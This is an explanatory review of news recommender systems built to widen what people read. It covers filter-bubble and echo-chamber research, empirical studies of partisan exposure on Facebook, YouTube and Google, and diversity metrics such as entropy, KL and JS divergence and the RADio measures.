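# Recommender and news systems designed to widen what people read: how they work and what they change

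## What are these systems, and what are they meant to correct?

A news recommender is software that selects and orders articles for a reader, usually by predicting which ones the reader will click. Online newspapers use recommenders to fill a personalised front page or a list of further stories. Aggregators such as Google News and Apple News use them to sort other publishers' articles, and social media platforms such as Facebook and YouTube use them to rank news among other posts and videos. This software now makes choices that human editors used to make, as Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues (2020) point out in *Diversity in News Recommendations*, a manifesto from a workshop of computer scientists, social scientists and legal scholars.

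Some recommenders and reading tools also aim to show people a wider range of topics, outlets and political viewpoints than they would otherwise see. Some do this by changing the ranking, while others keep the ranking and change the page, for instance by sorting the coverage of one event into contrasting groups. Their makers all worry that people read too narrowly, but they differ on what causes it.

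### How an ordinary recommender picks the news

*Personalized News Recommendation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual cycle. When a reader opens the app, the platform retrieves a small set of candidate articles from a large pool. The recommender scores each candidate by how well it fits the reader's inferred interests, and the app displays the highest-scoring ones. The platform records what the reader does with them and updates the reader's profile for the next visit.

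News is hard to recommend. Articles go out of date quickly, so a system has to judge them largely by their text instead of waiting for thousands of people to read them. Readers also seldom rate articles, so clicks are the main evidence of what they like.

POPROX is a research service that has sent subscribers a personalised newsletter of Associated Press stories since January 2025. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) explains how it scores articles. Its model turns the words of each headline into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the article is about, and combines the headlines a subscriber has clicked into one more vector. A new article's score is the dot product of its vector and the subscriber's, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

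Suppose a simple recommender describes every article by two numbers, one for politics and one for football, so that a political story is (1, 0) and a football story is (0, 1). A reader, Dana, has opened three football stories and one about the state budget, so the average of her clicks is (0.25, 0.75). A new football story therefore scores 0.75 and a new political story 0.25. If the newsletter has ten places and the day's candidates include ten football stories, football stories fill all ten, although a quarter of Dana's clicks went to politics. When Dana opens one of them, her average moves to (0.2, 0.8), and a new political story then scores only 0.2.

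Real profiles have many more numbers and use a learned weighting instead of a plain average. Even so, Higley and colleagues suspect that their own model has a similar fault. Its single vector per person may favour some topics over others, and it represents people with several unrelated interests poorly.

A click is weak evidence of interest. *Neural News Recommendation with Negative Feedback* (2021) gives an example from a test on real reading histories. One reader had opened two stories about the Oscars and closed both very quickly, and a version of the model that ignored the quick exits gave its highest score to another Oscars story.

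### Three meanings of "bias"

Designers who call a system "bias-aware" may have any of three targets in mind, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

One target is slant, the political leaning of an outlet or article. The system in *A Bias Aware News Recommendation System* (2018) gives the article on the screen a bias score and fetches coverage of the same topic from other outlets. It then plots the alternatives on a graph, with the bias score on one axis and the outlet's position between liberal and conservative on the other. The outlet positions come from a Pew Research study of the political views of each outlet's readers. This method is easy but rather crude, because it places every article according to the politics of its publisher's audience. *How to Effectively Identify and Communicate Person-Targeting Media Bias in Daily News* (Hamborg, Spinde and colleagues, 2021) instead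 analyses how individual articles portray the people in them. In its user study, recommending articles that framed the same event differently made respondents more aware of bias.

These systems also target selective exposure, readers' tendency to choose information that agrees with what they already believe. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, place it at the earliest stage of the broader confirmation bias, when people choose information but have not yet interpreted it. Psychologists were slow to agree that selective exposure exists. In the 1960s Freedman and Sears argued that much of the apparent selectivity was accidental, because people's schooling, jobs and friends bring them news they agree with without their seeking it. *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* summarises this position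 as "de facto selectivity".

Later work has mostly contradicted those who doubted that people prefer agreeable messages. *COVID-19 Echo Chambers* cites a meta-analysis of 91 studies spanning 52 years that found strong evidence for the preference, though a motive to be accurate weakens it slightly. *Refugees in the media* describes the preference as moderate in size. In a review of mainly American research, Resnick, Garrett and colleagues (2013), in *Bursting Your (Filter) Bubble*, concluded that agreeable messages attract people far more strongly than disagreeable ones repel them. This matters for designing a remedy, because someone who would never look for the other side's article may not much mind finding it on the page.

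The remaining target is the recommender's tendency to repeat past choices, as in Dana's newsletter. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind studied this feedback loop with a mathematical model in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019). At each step, a simulated recommender showed a simulated user five items. The user's interest in an item rose slightly after a click and fell by the same amount if the item was shown but not clicked. Under four of the five algorithms, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon shrank to the five items that clicks reinforced most. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed them faster than algorithms that had to learn them. The fifth algorithm picked items at random, and interests still drifted to extremes, but slowly. The model assumes that exposure affects interest, so it shows how a recommender can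 speed up or slow down this process but doesn't test whether news readers behave that way.

The feedback loop need not narrow each person's range. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation on Amazon shopping data in which individual shoppers bought a wider variety of things over time, while purchases across the whole population became concentrated on a few popular products. In the simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), users also came to behave more alike. Neither study concerns news, but both fit poorly with the popular idea that algorithms lead each person to see different things from everyone else.

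The biases can compound. *Towards Analyzing the Bias of News Recommender Systems Using Sentiment and Stance* (Alam, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) tested several recommenders on German articles about migration, labelled by stance. The more a user's past reading leaned one way, the more the text-based recommenders' recommendations leaned the same way. Switching off personalisation would remove that amplification but would not change the reader's existing leaning.

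### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The communication scholars Jamieson and Cappella define an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify the messages inside it and shield them from rebuttal. The Reuters Institute's literature review *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* stresses that the term does not specify a cause. People may end up in an echo chamber because of what publishers supply, how platforms distribute it, or what they themselves prefer. A filter bubble is an echo chamber created mainly by ranking algorithms, without any active choice by the user.

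Usage is loose. Jiang and colleagues reserve "echo chamber" for the reinforcement of a user's interest and "filter bubble" for the limited selection a system serves, while *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) uses one term for both. The Reuters Institute's version is the most useful for judging a remedy, because a better algorithm can only free people whom an algorithm has confined. It also sets a demanding standard of evidence. A person who reads one partisan newspaper and watches the BBC every evening is not in an echo chamber, so data from a single platform cannot establish that anyone is. (The review found that few people are, and no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.)

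People worried about personalised news before the current terms for the problem existed. Personalised newspapers existed on the early web, and in 1995 Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab popularised the name "the Daily Me" for a paper made to one reader's taste. Negroponte saw it as a convenience, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered it a danger to democracy. In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), Sunstein argued that a mixed society needs chance encounters with unsought topics and views, as well as a stock of common experiences, and that individuals would not necessarily choose either. Newspapers and evening broadcasts had supplied both. Sunstein's examples were services such as Zatso.com, where users ticked the subjects they wanted in a "personal newscast".

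By 2011, people no longer had to select their interests to get personalized information. The activist Eli Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble* described "prediction engines" that guess what people want from what they have done, creating "a unique universe of information for each of us". In the extract that Outlook Business printed as *Cause for Concern*, Pariser argues that this differs from picking a partisan channel in three ways: each person is alone in the bubble, cannot see it, and never decided to enter it. In The Marginalian's interview, *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Pariser said that what people are likely to click "isn't the same as the set of things we need to know".

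Researchers were already building alternatives. NewsCube (2009) grouped articles on one event by the aspect they emphasised. Opinion Space (2010) placed comments on a map according to their writers' values, and ConsiderIt (2012) had users assemble lists of pros and cons from one another's points. Balancer, which Resnick and colleagues described in 2013, used the browser to show people the left-right balance of their own reading.

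### From what is published to what is read

All these designs depend on a chain of three kinds of diversity. Supply diversity is the variety of what publishers put out, exposure diversity is the variety of what a person is shown, and consumption diversity is the variety of what that person reads. American media policy was long based on the assumption that each kind leads to the next, so encouraging competition among owners would produce varied content and varied audiences. *Does Offline Political Segregation Affect the Filter Bubble?* (2014) finds no definitive evidence for this in the research, and notes that competitive markets can produce similar content while monopolies can produce a varied supply. Platforms have little commercial reason to make what people see and read more varied because, as *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) argues, they profit from more consumption, whatever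 its variety.

Dana supports a proposed rise in the state minimum wage. The supply is the 400 new articles in the app this morning, of which 12 concern the proposal, some for it and some against. The exposure is Dana's list of 20, which contains two of the 12, both favourable. The consumption is the five articles Dana opens, four about football and one of the two favourable to the proposal.

Suppose the app's owners want to widen Dana's reading. They could add six more outlets, but this would achieve nothing if all six print the same agency report. They could add outlets with new arguments, but the ranking might never select them. They could force an opposing article into the list at place 15, but Dana won't see it after scrolling only to place 8. If they put it at the top, Dana could still skip it, or open it and leave after a few seconds. In several of these cases, the owners could truthfully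 say that the app had become more diverse.

In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) audited a working news app, using six months of records from 1,583 user profiles to compare what the app recommended with what people clicked. The biggest news category made up 37% of the recommended articles and 69% of the clicks. Part of the difference arises because people click fewer articles than they are recommended, and five articles cannot cover as many categories as a list of a hundred. Park corrected for this by comparing each user's clicks with random samples of the same size from that user's recommendations. This removed most of the gap in one common index of variety, but among users with enough data, the clicks were still more concentrated than the recommendations.

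Park also found that on days when the app had logged a recommendation list for a user, only about 11% of the articles the user clicked were on it. Headline modules accounted for about 65% of all clicks. If other apps are like this one, even a perfect re-ranking of the recommended list would not change most of what people read.

### Why widen anyone's reading?

Bernstein and colleagues give the usual reasons for widening what people read: democracy needs informed citizens, people who meet other views are more likely to tolerate them, and a public needs some shared knowledge of current affairs in order to argue about it. Advocates tend to present these together, but they are separate predictions, and one could hold for a given design while the others fail.

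If the aim is to inform citizens, wider reading should help people answer factual questions about public affairs and judge more accurately what others think. Resnick and colleagues note that people, especially those in a minority, overestimate how widely others share their views, and suggest that correcting this might help them accept the result as legitimate when they lose a vote.

Tolerance has to be measured separately, because a reader might learn a good deal about the other side's arguments and like its supporters no better. Researchers can ask people to rate the opposing party on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and see whether the ratings rise. Resnick and colleagues cite evidence that opposing information can push people further apart. They also cite evidence that like-minded media encourage people to take part in politics, a benefit that wider reading could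 reduce.

Measuring shared knowledge requires comparing how much different people's reading overlaps. Researchers call a lack of overlap fragmentation, and it can get worse even as every reader's individual diversity score improves. If Dana reads twenty stories on twenty subjects and a neighbour reads twenty stories on twenty other subjects, both have a varied diet but no stories in common to discuss. Studies can easily leave fragmentation out. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025), which tested a way of diversifying recommendations, leaves it to future work.

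## How narrow are people's information diets to begin with?

Online news reading in the United States was only mildly partisan when economists first measured it in detail, using audience data from 2009. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro gave each outlet a conservative share, the percentage of conservatives among its users who call themselves either conservative or liberal. A person's conservative exposure is the average share of the outlets that person visits, and the "isolation index" is the average conservative's exposure minus the average liberal's. The index would be 0 if everyone got their news from one site and 100 if conservatives and liberals had no site in common.

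The average conservative's exposure was 60.6%, about the same as for someone who reads only USA Today's site. The average liberal's was 53.1%, about the same as for someone who reads only CNN's. The index was therefore 7.5 points. By the same measure, broadcast television scored 1.8, cable television 3.3 and national newspapers 10.4, while people's families scored 24.3 and the friends they trust 30.3. The figures for family and friends may be too high, because the survey asked people to count only those who were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. But the online figure is low even without that comparison. Most visits went to a few large, fairly centrist sites, and someone who read only the New York Times site had a more liberal diet than 95% of online news readers.

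Group averages can be moderate even if each member reads very little from the other side. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) examined individuals' browsing records over three months in 2013. The records came from 50,000 active news readers in the United States who had installed a Microsoft browser toolbar and agreed to share their data. Two randomly chosen readers typically differed by 0.11 in the average conservative share of their outlets, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is the gap between ABC News and Fox News, which fits the earlier picture of mild segregation. Yet 78% of readers got most of their news from a single publication. Among readers who were not centrists, less than 5% of the articles they read from partisan outlets came from the other side.

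The two studies also seem to disagree about readers at the extremes. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that visitors to the conservative broadcaster Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the New York Times site. Flaxman and colleagues found that readers well to the right of Fox News took only about 3% of their partisan articles from left-leaning outlets. This is probably because Gentzkow and Shapiro counted visits to sites, while Flaxman and colleagues counted substantive articles, and people who visit the other side's outlets don't necessarily read much there.

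Flaxman and colleagues also compared how people reached articles. For opinion pieces, the typical distance between two readers was 0.13 when they visited an outlet's site directly, 0.17 when they came through social media and 0.20 when they came through a search engine. But readers also saw more opposing material through social media and search than through direct visits. Both can be true because a person who goes directly to a favourite site sees only that outlet, while a feed or search results offer several. Neither effect changed the total much, since direct visits accounted for 79% of the news reports people read and 67% of the opinion pieces.

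### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

Browsing records show what people opened but not what else they could have opened. Facebook's internal data cover both. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, who worked for Facebook, followed 226,000 hard-news stories among 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They called a story "cross-cutting" if the people who shared it were mostly on the other political side. Facebook's summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015), gives the cross-cutting share at each stage.

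| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If random users had shared it | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by the person's friends | 23% | 34% |
| Appearing in the person's feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked by the person | 20% | 29% |

The biggest drop in exposure to opposing stories comes from whom people befriend. Bakshy and colleagues also concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than the ranking algorithm did. This was true for conservatives but not for liberals. For conservatives, ranking made an opposing story 5% less likely to appear than an agreeable one, and they were then 17% less likely to click on it. For liberals, the figures were 8% and 6%.

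The effects of the algorithm and of users' choices are also harder to separate than the table suggests. The ranking depended partly on what users had clicked before, so some of the algorithm's share reflects earlier choices. Facebook also recommends friends, so some of the friends' share may reflect an algorithm. The sample may also differ from other American users, since only 9% stated their politics.

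González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the exercise for 208 million American users around the 2020 election. For each political news link, they compared the people who could have seen it, those who did see it, and those who clicked, liked, commented or reshared. Segregation was high and increased at each step, which suggested that the ranking algorithm had added to it. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts segregation at about 35 points among the people who saw links to each website. That is more than four times Gentzkow and Shapiro's figure for 2009, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the Facebook figure covers only links to political news, while Gentzkow and Shapiro counted all visits to large news and politics sites.

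Messing, a co-author of the 2015 study who had since left Facebook, disputed the algorithm's role in this. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing pointed out that segregation rose after ranking only when the researchers grouped links by website. When they treated each story separately, ranking made no difference on average.

The choice of unit matters because some websites carry material from both sides. Suppose liberals watch only liberal videos on YouTube and conservatives watch only conservative ones. The two groups look perfectly mixed when counted by website, since everyone is on YouTube, but have no overlap when counted by video. If Facebook's ranking favours links to partisan news sites over links to YouTube, segregation measured by website will rise even though people's feeds are no more one-sided than before. Messing offers this as one possible explanation.

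Counting by story is better for judging what people see than counting by website, which González-Bailón and colleagues warn understates segregation. Messing's correction therefore makes Facebook look more segregated overall, but it also removes most of the evidence that feed ranking was responsible. Messing finds slightly more segregation after ranking among links shared by users and Pages, but links shared in Groups offset this increase.

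### Testing the algorithm with automated accounts

Researchers can also isolate the algorithm by replacing people with automated accounts. In these sock-puppet audits, the accounts follow a script and the researchers record what the platform recommends. This gives researchers precise control over the accounts' behaviour, but *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) cautions that the findings may not hold for real people. The script may also be too weak to trigger the effect being studied. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched many left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but TikTok did not personalise their feeds politically.

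Audits of Twitter have produced mixed results. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a 2021 audit by Bandy and Diakopoulos in which the algorithmic feed showed more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) describes an audit of Twitter's friend recommender in which accounts that ignored the platform's suggestions of whom to follow built more homogeneous networks than accounts that used them.

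An audit that finds partisan recommendations can't show that the recommender made anyone's diet more partisan, because the person might have watched equally or more partisan videos without it. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built bots from 125 real viewing histories. The histories came from a large American panel and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, one a random sidebar recommendation and one a random homepage recommendation.

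On average, the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

The real people had probably found some of the videos in the copied histories through YouTube, so those histories don't reflect their preferences alone. The experiment also used data from after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so we can learn little from it about the older version. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the recommender was pushing these viewers further than they would have gone themselves.

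*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) recorded what people saw and what they engaged with in two separate waves. In both waves, the news people engaged with was more partisan than the news Google showed them. The small differences in what people saw came largely from the search terms they chose.

### Reading is more varied than liking

Outside researchers usually can't see what people read on a social media platform, so they often infer it from the likes and shares they can see. Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026), in *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, tested how misleading this inference is.

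The researchers built a copy of a social media site and filled it with real posts by British parliamentary candidates or US senators, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. They had the language model GPT-4o mini rate the posts' slant, and kept only those on which they and the model mostly agreed. The site showed the first 100 or so characters of each post, followed by a "Read more" button. Participants had two minutes with a feed of 100 posts in the UK, or 120 in the US. The order of the posts and the numbers of likes and shares shown were random. The researchers counted a click on "Read more" as attention and a like or share as engagement. Afterwards, participants placed themselves on a left-right scale from 0 to 10.

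The researchers ran the study once in the UK, with 2,257 people in the main analysis, and three times in the US, with 421, 382 and 236. For each action, they estimated how much higher the odds of choosing a right-leaning post over a left-leaning one were for participants whose politics were one standard deviation further right (roughly the typical distance from the average participant). Across the four studies, the odds were about 8% higher for "Read more" and about 90% higher for likes and for shares. In the American sample that matched the population on age, sex and party, the odds for likes and for shares more than tripled.

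Suppose Dana is one standard deviation to the left of the average participant, and the average participant treats both sides' posts alike. By the pooled estimates, about 52% of the posts Dana expands will lean left, compared with about 65% of the posts she likes. A researcher who sees only her likes will think her reading is much more one-sided than it is.

The likely reason is that a like is public and usually signals approval, whereas expanding a post doesn't commit the reader to anything. This weakens some familiar evidence. For example, *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites research that found more ideological segregation on Facebook than on Reddit, but that research compared how users interact, which may not match what they read. González-Bailón and colleagues combined clicks, likes and reshares in their last stage, so part of the increase there may reflect what people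 endorse.

The data don't support Barrie and colleagues' prediction that politics would make no difference to which posts people expanded. The small difference they found might be larger on a real platform, where names, pictures and replies make a post's politics obvious before anyone clicks. Participants saw only the first 100 characters, so some may have clicked "Read more" to find out which side a post was on and then liked it once they knew, which would widen the gap between the two measures.

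Errors in the left-right labels are less of a worry, because the main result held in simulations even when about 40% of the labels were wrong. But the participants came from online panels, and every post they saw was political. Most importantly, the researchers supplied a balanced feed. They showed that people will open posts from both sides when both are in front of them, which is encouraging for anyone designing a more varied feed. But people's real feeds also depend on whom they follow and what the platform ranks highly.

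### Mostly a myth, or a problem for a minority?

Most of the average results in these studies support sceptics about filter bubbles. The algorithm usually adds little to the narrowing of people's information diets and sometimes reduces it. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019) lists several earlier studies of Google's search engine that also found limited evidence of a bubble.

But an average can hide a small group with a very one-sided diet. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult Facebook users in the US. According to Iyer's summary, 20.6% of them got more than three quarters of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and Groups. That is more than 40 million people on a platform with over 200 million American adults. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it covers everything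 those sources post, including holiday photos, and an experiment that cut like-minded content by about a third changed none of the attitudes the researchers measured.

The better evidence for one-sided groups concerns political news. González-Bailón and colleagues found that a substantial part of the political news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, and they found no liberal equivalent. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false circulated in that part. Lazer, who co-led the study, told Northeastern Global News that Pages and Groups drove much of the segregation. People mostly choose which Pages to follow and which Groups to join, so the segregation could have arisen without a ranking algorithm. The equivalent group on YouTube is tiny. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found mostly far-right viewing in 1.12% of the histories they sampled.

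Both views can therefore be right, which makes the designers' job harder. A change to everyone's ranking mostly reaches people whose diets are already fairly mixed. YouTube was already suggesting more moderate videos to the heaviest far-right viewers than they went on to watch, so making the suggestions even more moderate might do little.

The sceptics' evidence is also becoming dated, and nearly all of it is American. In 2014, a Facebook user's friends largely determined which news could appear in the user's feed. Barrie and colleagues note that platforms now insert more posts from accounts people don't follow, and that TikTok is built around such recommendations. An algorithm that selects from everything on the platform can narrow or widen a person's information diet more than one that sorts friends' posts.

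### Narrow in ways that aren't partisan

Most people don't read enough news online for its political balance to matter much. Of the 1.2 million people Flaxman and colleagues began with, only 14% had read at least ten substantive news articles in three months, and only 4% had also read two opinion pieces. Some of the others no doubt got their news from television or radio, but many may have had little interest in it. On Facebook, links to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw around the 2020 election. A tool that balances left and right has nothing to balance when someone opens no political stories. People who do use a news app may still read about only a few subjects. In Park's audit, users' clicks were more concentrated by topic than the articles recommended to them.

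A diet can also be narrow in tone. Nieman Lab reported on an analysis of headline trials at the website Upworthy, in which each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. In *Negativity Biases Online*, Noh and Soroka (2025) examined whether differences in how strongly people prefer bad news last over time. They used six months of records from about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews, covering both the stories each person opened and those they passed over. Some people consistently chose more negative stories than others, and their personalised feeds differed in the same way.

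Noh and Soroka cite earlier work that links negative news to news avoidance and declining political engagement. A feed that gives equal space to left and right could therefore still be so negative that some readers stop opening it.

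## What counts as a diverse diet, and how is it measured?

Whether a news diet is diverse depends on what one counts. If half the articles in Dana's app lean left and half lean right, but all of them are gloomy stories about Congress by reporters in Washington, her diet is balanced in political slant but narrow in topic, tone and place.

Computer scientists who build recommenders have mostly checked that the items in a list aren't too similar. Legal and journalism scholars also want varied topics, several viewpoints on each topic, a suitable range of styles and formats, and news that reaches every group in society (Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek, 2025). One could also count the outlets or the people quoted in articles, or measure the split between local and world news.

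Articles on one topic can also differ in their frame, the angle from which they tell the story, and counting only topics misses this difference. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* uses a standard set of 15 frames and illustrates them with headlines about migration. A report that two people face charges over the deaths of migrants in a truck frames migration as crime. A story about interest-free loans to immigrants frames it as economics, and one about a law that unfairly targets Hispanics frames it as fairness.

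More of one of these kinds of variety can leave less room for another. If six of the ten articles in a list are about the minimum wage, they can cover several viewpoints and frames, but only four places remain for other topics.

Practitioners don't agree on which kind of diversity matters. For *Diversity of What?* (2024), Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked each to pick a diverse set of five items from fifteen. Their ideas of diversity varied so much that the researchers think a standard definition is unlikely, and suggest that each organisation explain what it means by diversity. Only two of the twelve worked at the news organisation, so the study is better evidence of the range of opinions than of which ones are common in newsrooms.

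A newsroom that has chosen to diversify viewpoints must still decide how much space to give each one. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues cite a distinction between "reflection", which gives views space in proportion to their place in society, and "openness", which gives them equal space. If 70% of the public supports the minimum wage rise, seven out of ten opinion pieces would favour it under reflection, and five under openness.

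### What each model of democracy asks for

*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) argues that the right kind of diversity depends on what one thinks democracy requires of citizens.

In the liberal model, citizens' main task is to vote. They may read whatever they like, provided they know enough when an election comes. A liberal recommender would therefore follow Dana's interests, let her change its settings, protect her privacy and avoid nudging her. Reading only about football is acceptable if she chose it freely. Narrow reading can be useful when it makes someone an expert, which Helberger calls an "expertise bubble".

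The participatory model expects citizens to take an active part in politics, so they need to know about the main issues, even those that don't interest them. A recommender based on this model would represent the main political viewpoints in proportion, supply background, and use an engaging or even emotional tone. It could nudge Dana from football towards politics.

In the deliberative model, people work out their views by comparing them with opposing ones. A recommender based on this model would give different views equal space, regardless of popularity, and favor content with a calm, rational tone. It would still use personal data, but to find arguments Dana hasn't seen.

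The critical model, which Helberger only sketches, gives prominence to marginalised voices and to content that provokes readers and challenges established opinion.

A list that suits one model can therefore fail under another. A rousing article that gets people to a protest suits a participatory recommender, but a deliberative one would avoid it. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard". That conclusion is useful mainly because it obliges designers to state their aims, though it doesn't tell them how to choose. The four models also aren't the only options. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that the debate has neglected agonism, a strand of democratic theory outside the liberal and deliberative traditions. As van Drunen and Vrijenhoek describe it, an agonistic recommender would encourage conflict between opponents while keeping them from seeing each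 other as enemies.

### Measuring the variety within a list

The traditional measure is the average distance between the items in a list. One chooses a distance d(i, j) between any two articles i and j, adds it up over every pair, and divides by the number of pairs. For a list of n articles:

average distance = [sum of d(i, j) over all pairs] ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

Suppose Dana's list has eight domestic stories and two world stories, and the distance d between two stories is 0 if they are the same kind and 1 otherwise. Sixteen of the 45 pairs are mixed, so the average distance is 16/45, or about 0.36. With five stories of each kind, it would be 25/45, or about 0.56.

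The distance between articles is usually calculated from their words or from vectors that represent their text. Two opposing columns on the minimum wage may be rated as close together because they use much the same vocabulary, while a match report and a budget story are rated as far apart. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues cite a user study in which such scores could be a good guide to how varied people found a list, but only with the right distance measure.

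Entropy measures how evenly a list is spread over its categories. If p(x) is the share of the list in category x, then

H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

where Σ means adding up over all the categories and ln is the natural logarithm. Dana's 80/20 list has an entropy of 0.50, and a 50/50 list has 0.69. These numbers are easier to understand as an effective number of topics, e^H. The 50/50 list has an effective number of 2, and the 80/20 list has 1.65, which means it is as varied as a list spread evenly over 1.65 topics.

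Neither measure shows whether the mix is good. A list that is 80% domestic news has the same entropy as one that is 80% world news, although one may reflect that day's events much more closely.

### Measuring the distance from a target

The alternative is to choose a target mix and measure how far the list departs from it. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence does this. If P(x) is category x's share of the target and Q(x) its share of the list, then

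KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)]

Suppose half of the day's news is domestic and half is world news. For Dana's 80/20 list, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. A 50/50 list scores 0, because it matches the target exactly. (Some researchers use logarithms to base 2, which turns 0.22 into 0.32.)

The target can be something other than the day's news. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing diverse recommenders, gives an example in which editors ask for equal numbers of mentions of two political parties. The target could also be the user's own history. Three-quarters of the stories Dana has opened are about football, so a list that is three-quarters football scores a perfect 0 against that target. A low divergence is therefore desirable only if the target was well chosen.

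Choosing a target mix also changes the ideal score on older measures. *D-RDW* (2025), which describes a diversity-seeking recommender, defines the ideal average distance as the best score a list can reach while keeping to the chosen mix, rather than the greatest possible for any list.

KL divergence has two awkward features. Swapping the target and the list changes the answer, in this case from 0.22 to 0.19. And if the list contains no world news at all, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing the target and the list with M, the average of the two:

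JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

With base-2 logarithms, it lies between 0 and 1. For Dana's 80/20 list, it is about 0.07. Researchers often report its square root instead, which is 0.27 for her list.

A list can be balanced by topic but politically one-sided. Suppose Dana's next list has five domestic and five world stories, so its topic divergence is 0. The available articles are half left-leaning and half right-leaning, but nine of Dana's ten lean left. The KL divergence for slant is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, more than twice the 80/20 list's topic divergence. Conversely, ten domestic articles on the minimum wage, five leaning each way, would have a KL divergence of 0 on slant and infinity on topics.

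### The RADio measures

*RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) expresses Helberger's models of democracy numerically. It refines five measures from an earlier paper, *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), so that each is the square root of a JS divergence between a user's list and a point of comparison. The table shows the comparison for each measure and the result expected under each model. A dash means there is no expectation.

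| Measure | What it compares | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Topics in the list and in the user's reading history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Reading difficulty in the list and in the user's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events in two users' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the list and in the available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
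| Representation | Political viewpoints in the list and in the available articles | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority voices in the list and in the available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

A low calibration score means that the list closely matches the user's history. Fragmentation is the only measure that compares users with each other. Comparing every pair takes too long on a large service, so the researchers sample pairs at random.

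The measures also give more weight to articles near the top of the list, since people are more likely to see them: an article in place r gets a weight of 1/r. If the two world stories in Dana's 80/20 list are in the top two places, they make up 51% of the weighted list, and the list almost matches the day's news. If they are in the bottom two, they make up 7%.

Representation is harder to interpret than the table suggests. A deliberative recommender should give viewpoints equal space, but the measure compares the list with the available articles, which may favor some viewpoints. A list that is more balanced than those articles can get the same score as one that is less balanced. An editor who wants equal space would do better to set an equal split as the target.

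Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues tested the measures on 2019 data from MSN News, comparing four click-predicting recommenders with a random selection and a list of the most popular articles. The random selection had the highest divergence on every measure, scoring 0.26 on representation, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 for the click-predicting recommenders. This is odd because a random selection should on average resemble the articles it comes from. The researchers don't recommend random lists, even for the critical model, where high scores are desirable.

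The labels behind the scores are also crude. The software counted a person named in an article as a minority voice if it couldn't match the name to a Wikipedia page, which would include most private citizens, whatever group they belong to. It measured activation by the strength of a text's sentiment, so a joyful article and an angry one score the same if their sentiment is equally strong. The formula also ignores how similar categories are, so replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party.

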